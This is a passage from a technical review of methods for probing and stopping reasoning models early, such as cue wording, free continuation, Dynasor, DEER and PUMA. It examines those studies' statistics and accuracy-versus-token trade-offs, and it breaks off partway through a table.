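Other researchers do close the block. *REChart* (2026), on editing charts, describes a common scheme that adds a sentence telling the model to stop, then the closing marker. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) stops Qwen3 with the model's own stop phrase, which mentions limited time, and compares this with adding only the closing marker, in case the hint of time pressure affects the answer. Wang and Zhu varied the wording but not the marker.

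The missing marker can't explain the whole gap, though. With thinking mode off, Qwen3-8B reasons in its ordinary reply and has no open thinking block to close, yet free continuation was still 49 to 62 points ahead of the cues.

### A lost sign and an unfinished calculation

Two problems illustrate how the early answers went wrong. In both, all eight of Qwen3-32B's free continuations from the 10% prefix were correct.

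The first problem is to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100. Each pair of terms adds up to −1 and there are 50 pairs, so the answer is −50. The model's early answer was 50, which may be the number of pairs or the size of the sum without its sign. It kept answering 50 when cued at later cuts, up to 80% of the trace. This is surprising because most traces would have stated −50 by then, so it would be worth checking whether the readout lost the minus sign.

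In the second problem, $f(x) = 2^x$ and the model has to find $\sqrt{f(f(f(f(1))))}$. The steps are

$$f(1) = 2, \quad f(2) = 4, \quad f(4) = 16, \quad f(16) = 65{,}536, \quad \sqrt{65{,}536} = 256$$

The early answer was 4. Wang and Zhu describe this as $f(1)$, the result of the first step, but $f(1)$ is 2, and 4 is the result of the second step. Either way, the model gave an intermediate value, like the 84 in the example about minutes.

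Wang and Zhu sorted all 208 failures into three types. In 59% the reply had at most two characters, in 30% it was a recognisable intermediate result, and in 11% it had the wrong sign or was off by one. These types overlap, because the first depends on length and the other two on the kind of mistake. For example, 50 and 4 both have at most two characters, so either could fit the first type. Wang and Zhu call the short replies random in one place, but elsewhere they compare them to a student copying down whatever is on the scratch pad, which would make many of them intermediate results. The 59% therefore doesn't show how often the model was guessing and how often it was partway through a correct calculation.

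The original grading script also had a bug. It removed closing brackets from the end of a reply before removing full stops, so if a reply ended in a bracket followed by a full stop, the bracket stayed and the script could mark a correct answer wrong. Wang and Zhu fixed this and report that an independent regrading found no further discrepancies.

However, their counts of the affected answers disagree. The summary of the set-up gives a total of 90. The appendix lists 12, 9, 11 and 24 for four of the configurations, which add up to 56, and about 170 for Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, marked as an extrapolation from a pilot run. The difference between 90 and 56 is 34, which would fit a pilot on 100 problems, since five times 34 is 170. Even 170 is less than 4% of that model's 4,500 early answers, so the fault matters little unless most of the cases came from the earliest cuts, though it affected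 the model behind the headline result more than any other.

### The gap as a distance between two distributions

Wang and Zhu also give the gap a mathematical interpretation. After a given prefix, let $P$ be the distribution of answers under free continuation and $Q$ the distribution under the cue. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in probability that they give to any set $S$ of answers:

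$$d(P, Q) = \max_S |P(S) - Q(S)| = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a |P(a) - Q(a)|$$

One possible choice for $S$ is the set that contains only the correct answer $a^*$. The maximum over all sets is at least as large as the difference for this one, so

$$P(a^*) - Q(a^*) \leq d(P, Q)$$

The gap in accuracy is therefore a lower bound on the distance. Suppose free continuation gives 5,040, 84 and 504 with probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and the cue gives them with probabilities of 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10. The gap for 5,040 and the distance are both 0.60. The distance can also be much larger than the gap. If free continuation gives 5,040 with probability 0.6 and 84 with probability 0.4, and the cue gives 5,040 with probability 0.6 and 504 with probability 0.4, the gap is zero but the distance is 0.4.

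The proof is correct, but the experiment doesn't measure $Q(a^*)$. It takes the most probable tokens as the early answer, which therefore scores either 1 or 0 on each problem. Suppose the cue gives the correct answer a probability of 0.45 and a wrong one 0.55, while free continuation gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The distance is 0.35, but the early answer is wrong, so the measured gap is 0.8, more than twice the distance it is supposed to bound from below. The error goes the other way on other problems, and some of it will cancel out across 500 problems, but the average gap isn't guaranteed to be a lower bound. Sampling several replies to the cue, as with the free continuations, would solve this.

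The inequality also doesn't explain why the distributions differ. Wang and Zhu attribute the distance to the cue, which they think pushes the model away from text it would naturally write. As evidence, they cite the gap shrinking along the trace, from 54 points at the 10% cut to less than 5 at 70%. But the cue both adds unfamiliar words and takes away the rest of the reasoning. Even a perfectly natural cue would leave a gap if the model needed that reasoning, and this gap would also shrink as the model completed more of its reasoning before the cut.

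### Does the model already know the answer?

When Qwen3-32B continued freely from the 10% cut on a sample of MATH-500 problems, its continuations averaged 2,276 tokens, compared with 2,163 in the rest of the original trace. If the model already had the answer at the cut and only needed a natural way to state it, the continuations should have been short. Instead, it did about as much reasoning as it would have done anyway, so its success shows only that it could solve the problem from there, not that it had already solved it.

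Three further results point the same way. The first comes from very short prefixes. Wang and Zhu repeated the test on 50 problems with cuts as early as 2% of the trace, or about 60 tokens, which is hardly enough to restate the problem. Free continuation was already correct 90% of the time, and it was still at 88% when the model had half of the trace. Over the same range the early answers improved from 32% to 91% correct, so at the halfway point they were slightly ahead. The curve that moves with the reasoning is the one from the cue. (The percentages fit a total of 34 problems, not 50, so it seems that 16 problems were left out. If those were the ones the model couldn't solve, a high success rate from the start is even less surprising.)

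For the second result, Wang and Zhu took 50 problems and replaced 30% of the tokens in the 10% prefix with random ones. The average success of free continuation fell only from 97.5% to 94.8%. They take this to mean that the answer is deeply embedded in the model's state. A simpler explanation is that the model didn't need the prefix, because the question was intact and the model could ignore a few hundred tokens of partly garbled text and start again. When they did the same to the first half of the trace, success fell further, from 97.8% to 88.5%, perhaps because there was more useful work to lose or more garbled text to ignore.

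The most direct test is to remove the prefix altogether. Wang and Zhu had the model solve each problem eight times from scratch and took the most common answer. On the problems they classed as solvable, Qwen3-32B was right 87.6% of the time, compared with 89.0% for free continuation from the first 10% of the trace. The first figure is for a majority vote, while the second is an average over single continuations. A vote usually does better than a single attempt, so the prefix may have helped by more than the 1.4-point difference.

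The first half of the trace added 6.4 points on MATH-500. On GPQA-Diamond, the first tenth added between 0.2 and 3.4 points, depending on the model, and the first half added between 4.7 and 8.8. These differences measure progress better than the raw rates because they exclude what the model could do without the trace.

Wang and Zhu reply that a model can recover the answer both with and without the prefix because it has already computed it. But success without the prefix can't be evidence about what the prefix contains. Such success also undermines their claim that between 52% and 88% of the tokens come after the answer is recoverable. They treat the answer as recoverable from the first cut where the free continuations pass the threshold, and the earliest cut is at 10% of the trace. If a model solves a problem every time from scratch, this rule counts the other 90% as coming after the answer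 is recoverable, whatever the trace contains.

Another of their comparisons seems to contradict this one. It gives Qwen3-32B 71.8% for the vote over eight fresh attempts, well below the 82% the model scored with a single trace. A vote could do that badly only if the model were often consistently wrong on problems it sometimes gets right. A more likely explanation is that the two comparisons used different sets of problems. If about 410 of the 500 were solvable, 87.6% of those would be 359 problems, which is 71.8% of 500. The lower figure would then count the remaining 90 or so problems as failures without testing them. Wang and Zhu use that figure to argue that the prefix carries information that fresh attempts can't recover. If this explanation is right, the figure doesn't support their argument.

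They also had no cued baseline for an empty prefix. *ThinkJev* (2026) gets one by reading a single trace at several lengths, including zero tokens, and always closing it with the same stop sentence. Without that baseline, it isn't clear how many of the correct early answers (34%) depended on the reasoning. Probably few did, since on the smaller set of problems the early answers were right about as often at the 2% cut (32%) as at the 10% cut (35%).

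#### When the answer is there and the readout misses it

A badly chosen cue can fail to bring out an answer that the model has. Li, Qiu and Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision-Language Models*, showed this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which handles images and text, on the school science questions of ScienceQA. When they read the option letters straight after the question, the model was right 80.76% of the time. When they added "Let me think step by step." and still read the letters at the next token, accuracy fell to 45.48%, and the model chose the first option on about 94% of the questions.

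They then trained a linear activation probe on the model's state at that same position, and it identified the correct option 78.94% of the time. So the information was present, and the instruction had only made a letter an unlikely next word. The effect depended on wording here too. With "Reasoning:" in place of the longer sentence, accuracy was 77.18%. On another benchmark, the longer sentence even improved accuracy.

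Unlike with the 10% prefixes, the model here could answer most of the questions without any reasoning, so it already had an answer that could be lost. The probe also read the model's state at the cut, with no further tokens in which to compute an answer. Such a probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information, but it does distinguish an answer that is already present from one the model could work out later. Wang and Zhu couldn't run this test because their interface gave them text and some token probabilities but no internal activations. Their results are compatible with some hidden answers at the 10% cut, but don't show how many.

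#### Harder problems and wrong answers

Free continuation is more informative when the model can't reliably solve the problem from scratch. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) cut traces from five reasoning models after 75% of their tokens and let the model finish each one again. The study kept only problems that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and recorded how often the second ending gave the same answer as the first. GPT-OSS-120B's results on two of the benchmarks were as follows:

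| Benchmark | Correct answer came back | Wrong answer came back |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 95.5% | 61.7% |
| FrontierScience-Olympiad | 66.0% | 22.3% |

On the science problems, the model failed to reproduce a third of its correct answers when it continued from three quarters of the original trace, so the outcome on these problems was still undecided late in the reasoning. Across the five models, a model was more likely to reproduce a correct answer on a problem it usually solved, which again suggests that agreement partly measures how easy the problem is.

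The last column shows that agreement doesn't mean the model knows the answer. Wrong answers came back less often than correct ones, and Iwase and colleagues use this difference to weight the votes when combining many traces. But on the AIME, more than 60% of GPT-OSS-120B's wrong answers came back, so a prefix can also commit a model to a mistake.

### What eight samples can guarantee

Eight continuations give only a rough estimate of how often the model would succeed from a prefix. Wang and Zhu use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of $N$ independent samples is likely to be from the true rate $p$:

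$$\Pr\left(|\hat{p} - p| \geq \varepsilon\right) \leq 2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$$

They state that with eight samples, the estimate is within 0.25 of the true rate with at least 91% probability. But for $N = 8$ and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the exponent is −2 × 8 × 0.0625 = −1, so the right-hand side is $2/e$, or about 0.74, and the inequality guarantees only 26%. Guaranteeing 91% would take 25 samples. *PS-PPO* (2026) uses 32 samples per prefix to estimate success rates halfway and three quarters of the way through a solution, which raises the guarantee to 96%.

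Hoeffding's inequality gives a worst-case bound, so the actual probability with eight samples is usually higher than 26%. If the true rate is 0.5, the binomial distribution gives a 93% chance that the estimate is within 0.25 of it. At a true rate of 0.51, the chance drops to 83%, because two correct samples out of eight is then just outside the range. Eight samples therefore have some value, but they don't guarantee the 91%.

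A second result also doesn't account for the number of tries. It is meant to guarantee that when the continuations pass the threshold of 0.75, the true rate is at least 0.5 with a probability of 91%. Suppose a model solves a problem half of the time, whatever prefix it gets. At any one cut, the probability that six or more of eight continuations are correct is 14%. Over nine cuts, the chance of passing the threshold at least once is 75%. Taking the first cut that passes as the settling point would therefore give most of these traces one, even though the model's success rate never changed.

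Wang and Zhu build an early-exit method on this rule. It samples eight continuations at each cut, starting at 10%, stops at the first cut where enough of them agree, and returns the most common answer. For Qwen3-32B in thinking mode on MATH-500, they report 82% accuracy, the same as with the full trace, while using 72% less of it. But the 72% doesn't count the tokens in the continuations. In the sample where they measured lengths, the full trace had about 2,400 tokens. Stopping at 10% would take about 240 tokens for the prefix and eight times 2,276 for the continuations, almost eight times as many as the full trace. Wang and Zhu estimate a factor of 3.9. The user wouldn't get the answer sooner either, even if all eight continuations ran in parallel, because each is about as long as the reasoning it replaces.

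In practice, the method also has to rely on agreement between the continuations, because nobody can check the answers while the model is running. On two of 17 MATH-500 problems that Qwen3-32B got wrong, at least six of the eight continuations from the 10% cut gave the same answer. The same happened on four of ten GPQA-Diamond problems that Qwen3-8B got wrong.

### Following the whole distribution of answers

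*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) samples 16 free continuations every 16 tokens, starting from the empty prefix, and records the share of every answer instead of only the correct one. The paper defines the result as the distribution of answers over everything the model might still write, which doesn't imply that the model already has the answer. The samples from the empty prefix show what the model would have answered without the trace.

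Three measures describe how this distribution changes across cuts. Let $p_k(a)$ be the share of answer $a$ at cut $k$. The effective number of answers is $e^{H(p_k)}$, where $H$ is the entropy. The movement between two cuts is the total variation distance between their distributions. A trace counts as committed from the first cut after which one answer's share stays at or above 0.8.

Suppose the 16 continuations split 12 to 4 for option A at the empty prefix, 12 to 4 for B at the next cut, and 16 to 0 for B at the last. The effective number of answers is 1.75 at the first two cuts and 1 at the last, where the trace commits to B. An entropy curve would be flat between the first two cuts, although the leading answer has changed and the distribution has moved by 0.5.

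If B is correct, Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues call this trace a rescue, because the reasoning led the model from a wrong leading answer to the right one. If A is correct, they call it an escape, because the right answer led at the start and then lost its lead. In other wrong traces, the correct answer never leads, or leads only for a time. In a stochastic miss, the correct answer leads at the end, but the original trace happened to give another one. Someone who reads only a single early answer at each cut could easily mistake such a miss for a model that had settled on a wrong answer.

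They applied this to 16 open-weight models on arithmetic, algebra and school science questions. On every measure, traces from the same model on the same benchmark varied more than the averages of different models did, so a model's average settling point is a poor guide to any single trace. In six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the tuned models had fewer candidate answers at once, changed their leading answer less often and settled on an answer earlier.

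Part of the variation between traces must be sampling noise, because the measures come directly from the 16 sampled answers. If two options are equally likely at two neighbouring cuts, the sampled distributions will differ by about 0.14 on average, which looks like movement. Noise also affects commitment. If the true share of an answer is 0.9 at ten cuts in a row, the chance that all ten estimates are at least 0.8 is only about one half, so many steady traces would seem to commit late.

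The results also provide little evidence about long reasoning traces. Only one of the 16 models was trained specifically to reason, and Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues limited generation to 600 tokens. A trace of that length needs 624 continuations. A trace of 2,878 tokens, the average for Qwen3-32B in thinking mode on MATH-500, would need 2,896. If each continuation were as long as the part of the trace it replaced, the continuations would total about four million tokens for a single problem.

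## Stopping when repeated early answers agree

Sampling full continuations at every cut uses far more compute than it saves, so a practical early exit needs a signal that takes less compute. A common method prompts the model for an early answer at regular intervals and ends the reasoning once the last few answers agree. The assumption is that a model has finished solving a problem when it keeps giving the same answer.

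Fu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex*, built this rule into Dynasor, a system for running language models efficiently. Every 64 tokens, Dynasor adds a cue in which the model announces that it has suddenly found the answer, followed by the opening of a box. It records the reply and lets the model continue. If $y_j$ is the answer at probe $j$, the agreement at probe $k$ is the share of the last $w$ answers that match the newest one:

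$$C_k = \frac{1}{w} \sum_{j=k-w+1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[y_j = y_k]$$

The reasoning ends when $C_k$, the agreement among recent answers, reaches a threshold. For example, if the last five answers are 12, 84, 84, 5,040 and 84, the agreement is 3/5, or 0.6. Replies that contain a word such as "wait" or "hmm" don't count towards the agreement.

Fu and colleagues report that this saved 11% to 29% of tokens on single reasoning traces at the same accuracy. They tested three distilled DeepSeek models on MATH-500, the AIME and AMC 2023, whose competition problems are somewhat easier than the AIME's. The larger figure in their abstract, up to 50%, comes from methods that sample or search many reasoning paths.

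The Dynasor paper also includes a proof that stopping this way preserves accuracy. The proof assumes that once the distribution of answers has stayed the same for long enough, it will never change again. That assumption is the point in dispute, so the proof can't settle it. The proof also requires far more probes than Dynasor uses, since the default setting stops after three matching answers. With only two possible answers, the proof's bound requires a window of about 2,600 probes to be 90% certain that every estimated distribution is within 0.1 of the true one. At one probe every 64 tokens, that is about 166,000 tokens of reasoning.

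Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, probe at the end of every sentence instead. They add the closing marker, take the model's most probable answer, and stop after a fixed number of identical answers in a row. The conference abstract by Liu and Wang highlights NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions, where the rule saved over 40% of tokens and improved accuracy. It also describes their methods in general as causing little or no loss of accuracy, but this rule did much worse on harder questions. These are the results for a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1:

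| Benchmark | Accuracy, full trace | Accuracy, stopping on agreement | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | 35.0% | 38.4% | 36.7% |
| GSM8K | 89.4% | 87.6% | 18.3% |
| MATH-500 | 91.0% | 55.0% | 74.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 33.3% | 14.1% | 76.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 13.3% | 82.0% |

Liu and Wang also found that, on MATH-500, the last change of answer came most often about 80% of the way through the trace, which would leave only the last fifth to cut. A rule that saves three quarters of the tokens must therefore usually stop before the answer has settled. A small network that they trained on the model's activations saved only 17% of the tokens on MATH-500 but kept accuracy at 90%.

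### Testing the rule on saved traces

These results could mean that agreement is a poor signal, or just that the rule's window was too short. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, published in 2026, Mo, Zhao and Geng tested thousands of versions of the rule to find out which. With each of two models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B, they generated one trace per problem for each of three random seeds on MATH-500, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024, for a total of 3,420 traces. They ran all the probes afterwards, on fixed prefixes of the saved text, so that every stopping rule was tested on the same reasoning.

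They also charged each rule for the tokens that its probes produced. If the full trace has $B$ tokens, the rule stops at token $s$, and the probes up to that point have produced $p$ tokens, then

$$\text{gross saving} = \frac{B - s}{B}, \qquad \text{net saving} = \frac{B - s - p}{B}$$

Suppose a rule stops a 4,000-token trace at token 2,000, after 31 probes with ten-token replies. This saves 50% of the tokens before counting the probe replies and 42% after.

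This doesn't count rereading the prefix for each probe, because a server can store its earlier computations and reuse them. Mo and colleagues calculate that without such storage, the fixed schedules would make the model read 11 to 53 times as many tokens as it wrote in the full traces. Anyone who probes through an interface that charges for the whole prompt each time would lose money on the method.

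### Agreement on an answer the model later drops

On one MATH-500 problem, the 7B model answered 37 at ten probes in a row, from about token 128 to about token 704. A rule that requires three matching answers stops at token 256 and returns 37. When the model was free to continue, it reached the correct answer, 46.

A window of 12 probes would have avoided that mistake, but some wrong answers last longer. On a problem about the cosine of an angle, the same model answered 0 at the first 27 probes, which cover nearly half of a 3,683-token trace. Most of its next replies were just option letters, although the question had no options. It settled on the correct answer, −24/25, only at the last seven probes.

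A stricter rule that ignored single letters and never stopped before token 2,048 could get this problem right, because it would skip both the zeros and the letters. But the third −24/25 in a row comes at token 3,392, so stopping there saves only 291 tokens. By then the model has replied to 53 probes. If the replies average more than five and a half tokens, they use more tokens than the early exit saves.

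In 1,500 traces from the 7B model on MATH-500, Mo and colleagues looked for the first point where three answers in a row agreed without a hedging word. Almost every trace had such a point, but the agreed answer was correct only 50.5% of the time, compared with 90.7% for the full traces. In nearly half of the traces (736), the answers agreed at some point on one that the model later dropped, and 620 of these traces ended with the correct answer.

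Agreement is better evidence that an answer is correct when it comes from separate traces. If a model solves a problem five times from scratch, a mistake in one attempt would probably not recur in the others. Successive probes of a single trace share nearly all of their text, so a mistake in an early sentence can affect every later answer, and ten matching answers may be little more informative than one.

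### Two cues on the same prefix

The agreed answer may also depend on the cue. Fu and colleagues wrote that the cue's exact wording is not critical, as long as it makes the model answer immediately. Mo and colleagues tested this by cueing the model twice from each prefix, once with their own short boxed cue and once with Dynasor's. The two cues produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace, but only 16% in the final third.

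Over all 46,360 pairs, the accuracy of the answers from the two cues differed by only 0.9 percentage points, so it is unlikely that one cue is simply worse than the other, as some of Wang and Zhu's five wordings were. However, this average over whole traces could hide a larger difference in the first tenth.

Mo and colleagues conclude that an early cue forces the model to answer before its reasoning has converged. They argue that if the model had already settled on a wrong answer, both cues should have produced it. This is plausible, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of wording.

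Sampling noise alone could produce a high rate of disagreement. If the model samples its replies, giving one answer a probability of 0.6 and four others 0.1 each, two runs of the same cue will disagree 60% of the time. Choosing the most probable answer removes this randomness, but near-ties can still cause disagreement. If 84 has a probability of 0.41 and 5,040 has 0.40, almost any change to the input could reverse their order. A near-tie would still support the view that the model hasn't settled on an answer, but the wording would matter much less than one might infer from the 54%.

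Parsing errors are another possible cause. One cue might produce an option letter and the other a number, or the comparison might treat 1/8 and 0.125 as different answers. If these errors were equally common throughout the trace, they could explain at most 16 of the 54 points, since total disagreement in the final third is only 16%. But they may well be more common early on.

Mo and colleagues don't report the temperature of the probes, the gap between the two most probable answers, or how often the same cue gives different answers when repeated. The last would be the most useful. If repeats of one cue disagreed 30% of the time in the first tenth of the chain, only about 24 of the 54 points could be attributed to the cue's wording. Without that rate, the test shows that early answers are unstable, but not how much of the instability comes from the cue.

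### What the wrong stops had in common

Two annotators labelled all 134 cases in which the 7B model's early answers agreed on a wrong value during one run on MATH-500. In 76 cases (56.7%), the model had not converged on any answer, and its reply was an intermediate result, a placeholder or a guess. Another 25 (18.7%) were format artefacts. For example, when asked what fraction of 2 feet is 3 inches, the model replied "D" at every probe for more than two thirds of the trace. The model had settled on a wrong answer in only 33 cases (24.6%).

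These shares probably overstate how often a more careful rule would stop on unfinished reasoning. Mo and colleagues point out that the cases came from a rule with a short window, where answers that haven't converged are most common. This run also limited each trace to 3,072 tokens, far fewer than in the main experiment.

A comparison on a larger set of traces varied only the window, the number of consecutive answers that had to agree. All the rules probed every 128 tokens and could not stop before token 512.

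| Matching answers required | Stops on an answer the model later dropped | Net tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.3% | 91.8% |
| 3 | 33.7% | 75.9% |
| 5 | 20.5% | 59.7% |
| 12 | 10.6% | 32.0% |
| 24 | 7.0% | 12.9% |
| 30 | 7.2% | 8.2% |

With a window of 12, the rule stopped 216 times on an answer that the model abandoned later in the full trace. In 155 of these cases, the early answer was wrong and the final answer was right. In 45 cases both were wrong, and in the other 16 the early answer was right and the final answer was wrong.

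Some imbalance between the 155 correct answers lost and the 16 saved is inevitable. Mo and colleagues note that these traces ended with the correct answer 93.3% of the time, so an early stop had many more chances to lose a correct answer than to save one. The counts also leave out traces that hit the token limit. If those count as wrong, the number of saved answers rises from 16 to 57, for a net loss of 98 correct answers over 3,420 traces, or 2.9 percentage points. Nearly nine in ten stops at this window returned the same answer as the full trace, so agreement carries some information, but the remaining stops lose too much accuracy for the tokens they save.

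### 3,520 rules and three gates

To check whether any version of the rule would work, Mo and colleagues combined eight window sizes, from one probe to 30, with three levels of required agreement: 60%, 80% and 100%. They also varied the probing schedule, how early a rule could stop the reasoning, and whether it ignored hedged or badly formatted answers. This produced 3,520 rules.

They divided the problems into training (60%), development (20%) and test (20%) sets. A rule had to pass at least one of three gates on the development set:

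| Gate | Largest loss of accuracy | Smallest net saving | Share of environments that must save tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 1.0 point | 10% | 80% |
| Balanced | 2.0 points | 20% | 80% |
| Token-efficient | 3.5 points | 30% | 70% |

An environment here is one combination of model, benchmark and random seed. The averages weight all 18 environments equally. Mo and colleagues call the test preregistered because they fixed the rules and gates in a protocol file before looking at the held-out data, though they didn't deposit the file with an outside registry.

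None of the 3,520 rules passed any gate. Only 40 stayed within one point of the full chain of thought's accuracy, and the best of those saved 0.2% of the tokens. Saving 10% lowered accuracy by at least 2.7 points, and saving 30% lowered it by at least 11.8. Even without counting the probes' overhead, the best rule within one point saved only 2.1%.

The gates are harder to pass than they look because the development set has only six AIME problems per environment. Losing one AIME answer lowers that environment's accuracy by 16.7 points and the average over all 18 environments by 0.93 points, which is nearly the whole drop the conservative gate allows. Losing a MATH-500 answer lowers the average by only 0.06 points. When Mo and colleagues weighted every problem equally, still no rule passed, but the best one within the one-point limit saved 9.1%, just short of the required 10%.

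The result also varied between the sets of problems. On the training set, 478 rules passed the conservative gate, and 364 of those also passed it on the test set. Their median loss was 4.5 points on the development set and 0.6 on the test set. The protocol required success on the development set, so Mo and colleagues are right that nobody could have selected these rules under it, but a different division of the problems might have let some through. The evidence that no rule works is therefore weaker than the evidence that checking for agreement takes a lot of compute.

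The released version of Dynasor did far worse than the best of these rules. At its default setting, it lost 56 to 70 points of accuracy while saving 77% to 90% of the tokens. Dynasor did much better in other reproductions. Yang and colleagues also required three matching answers, and on MATH-500 the 7B model used 23% fewer tokens while its accuracy rose from 87.4% to 89.0%. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) ran Dynasor on the same model and benchmark and saved 31% of the tokens, but accuracy fell from 90.0% to 84.2%.

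These versions can't all apply the same rule in the same way. They may space their probes differently, which matters because three matching answers within a few hundred tokens are weaker evidence than three spread over a thousand. They may also differ in what happens after the stop. A system can return the probed answer or let the model write a conclusion, in which it might still correct itself.

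### Stopping on confidence instead

Mo and colleagues put a different method through the same gates as a control. This was DEER, the early-exit method of Yang and colleagues, which asks how confident the model is in one early answer instead of whether several answers agree. It works as follows:

1. The model reasons until it is about to write a transition word such as "Wait".
2. DEER replaces that word with a cue for the final answer, and the model writes a trial answer.
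3. If the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities is above a threshold, the reasoning ends and the model writes its conclusion. Otherwise the model continues from the point where it was interrupted.

Yang and colleagues report that DEER shortened traces by 19.1% to 80.1% on average, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 0.3 to 5.0 points. Mo and colleagues tested a variant that submits the trial answer itself, with 14 different thresholds, and it passed all three gates. On the training and development sets together, it lost 0.5 points of accuracy at a net saving of 28%, while the best agreement rule lost 6.0 points for the same saving. It also passed on the test set and on two models that were not used to choose the threshold.

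However, confidence-based stopping passed only with thresholds stricter than the usual 0.95. On the development set, a threshold of 0.995 lost 0.33 points and saved 28.2%, while 0.95 lost 5.9 points, saved 34.8% and failed every gate. So stopping on confidence isn't automatically safe either, but it has the advantage that a stricter threshold quickly reduces the loss and still leaves a useful saving.

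DEER differs from the agreement rules in what it measures and where it probes. To separate these two differences, Mo and colleagues also ran the agreement rules at DEER's transition words, and ran DEER's confidence rule on their own probing schedule.

| Signal | Where the model is cued | Largest net saving within one point of accuracy | Gates passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Regular or event-based schedule | 0.2% | 0 |
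| Agreement | Transition words | 3.9% | 0 |
| Confidence | Regular or event-based schedule | 13.9% | 0 |
| Confidence | Transition words | 28.3% | 3 |

The choice of signal mattered more, but DEER needed both changes to pass. Probing at transition words helps mainly by reducing computation, since it took 8.6 trial answers per problem compared with about 62 probes on the dense schedule. It didn't make agreement any safer, since saving 10% of the tokens with the agreement rules lost at least 2.7 points on the regular schedule and at least 3.8 at transition words.

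DEER's advantage probably comes from using the probabilities, which an agreement rule ignores. If 37 is the leading answer at ten probes with a probability of 0.4 each time, the answers agree perfectly, but the model would not stop at any of those probes under a confidence threshold of 0.995.

Other researchers have found weaknesses in DEER, though *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* doesn't depend on DEER being the best available method. According to *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026), Qwen3 models tend to be overconfident in their trial answers, so DEER also requires these models to produce their closing marker after the trial answer. On MATH-500, a rule based only on the closing marker was more accurate than one based only on confidence. Trial answers also use tokens. When Min and colleagues counted all of these tokens, they found that Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B used more than four times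 as many tokens on GPQA-Diamond with DEER as with ordinary reasoning.

Mo and colleagues limit their conclusion to agreement used alone, and suggest that it might still be useful as one condition among several. They searched with a single cue, on competition mathematics with checkable answers, and don't know whether the result extends to programming, open-ended questions or agents. They also didn't vary how independent the probes were, so their explanation for why agreement fails rests partly on argument.

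### Checking first whether the reasoning repeats itself

Min and colleagues had already built such a method, PUMA. They argue that a stable answer shows only that the model is ready to answer, not that its reasoning is complete. PUMA therefore looks for signs that the model is repeating itself before prompting it for an answer.

PUMA uses a small embedding model to turn each step of the trace into a vector. Min and colleagues trained the embedding model to place a step close to earlier ones if it only restates them, and further away if it adds something new. When the cosine similarity between a step and the one before it is above 0.35, PUMA marks the step as a possible place to stop and prompts the reasoning model for a trial answer. The reasoning model then continues to the next marked step, where PUMA prompts it again. PUMA ends the reasoning if the two answers match, the confidence in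 the first is above 0.98, and the confidence in the second is no more than 0.03 lower.

Suppose the model answers 5,040 at the first marked step with a confidence of 0.985, and again at the second with 0.96. The second value is above 0.955, so PUMA stops. If it had been 0.95, the model would have continued.

PUMA also has a fallback for traces that never pass these checks. Once a trace is more than 50 steps long and has several repetitive steps in a row, PUMA stops if the best trial answer so far had a confidence above 0.8.

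Across five models and five benchmarks, Min and colleagues report an average saving of 26.2% with no loss of accuracy. On the 7B DeepSeek model, they also removed each part in turn:

| Version | Average accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 58.0% | 0% |
| PUMA | 60.2% | 35.6% |
| Without the repetition check | 56.1% | 46.0% |
| Without the agreement check | 57.3% | 37.8% |
| Without the confidence check | 53.7% | 55.3% |
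| Without the fallback | 59.2% | 22.6% |

Removing the confidence check hurt performance the most, which fits the comparison between DEER and the agreement rules. Agreement contributed 2.9 points, so it seems to help when other signals limit where it applies. The fallback accounts for more than a third of PUMA's saving, and most of the traces it ended would have reached a wrong answer anyway.

PUMA's average accuracy was 60.2%, compared with 58.0% for full reasoning, but this is weak evidence that stopping early improves accuracy. The gain comes entirely from the two AIME sets, which have only 30 problems each but count as much as the larger benchmarks. On AIME 2024, accuracy rose from 50% to 60%, a difference of three problems. On MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, a larger set of difficult competition problems, PUMA scored 0.4 and 2.0 points lower than full reasoning. Min and colleagues say they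 averaged over three random seeds, but every AIME score in their main comparison corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 30, which is unlikely for averages of three runs.

Min and colleagues expect PUMA to work less well when traces are very short, badly structured or hard to divide into steps. They trained the repetition detector mainly on text, so other domains may need a new threshold. For programming problems, they raised it from 0.35 to 0.50, and PUMA then saved 18% to 19% of tokens and lost at most 1.5 points of accuracy.

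## What closing the thinking block does to the model

Most early-exit methods finish by inserting the closing marker into the trace and letting the model write its reply. Many early-answer probes insert the same marker before the cue. Both assume that an inserted marker works like one the model writes itself, after which the model normally stops reasoning and answers. *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (Koh, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on four models and found that it often fails for two of them.

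### A second closing marker

Koh and colleagues tested two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 (1.5 and 14 billion parameters), Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B on questions from GSM8K, MATH-500, AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and GPQA-Diamond. They chose where to cut the reasoning using DEER (Yang and colleagues' confidence rule) and Dynasor's rule, which requires three matching answers. They then inserted the closing marker without a worded cue and let the model write. In some replies the model kept reasoning, wrote a second closing marker, and only then answered.

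The table shows averages over the five benchmarks. The last two columns compare average token counts with those for full reasoning, excluding tokens spent on probes.

| Model and method | Replies with a second marker | Reasoning tokens saved | Reasoning and reply tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B, DEER | 2.2% | 26% | 19% |
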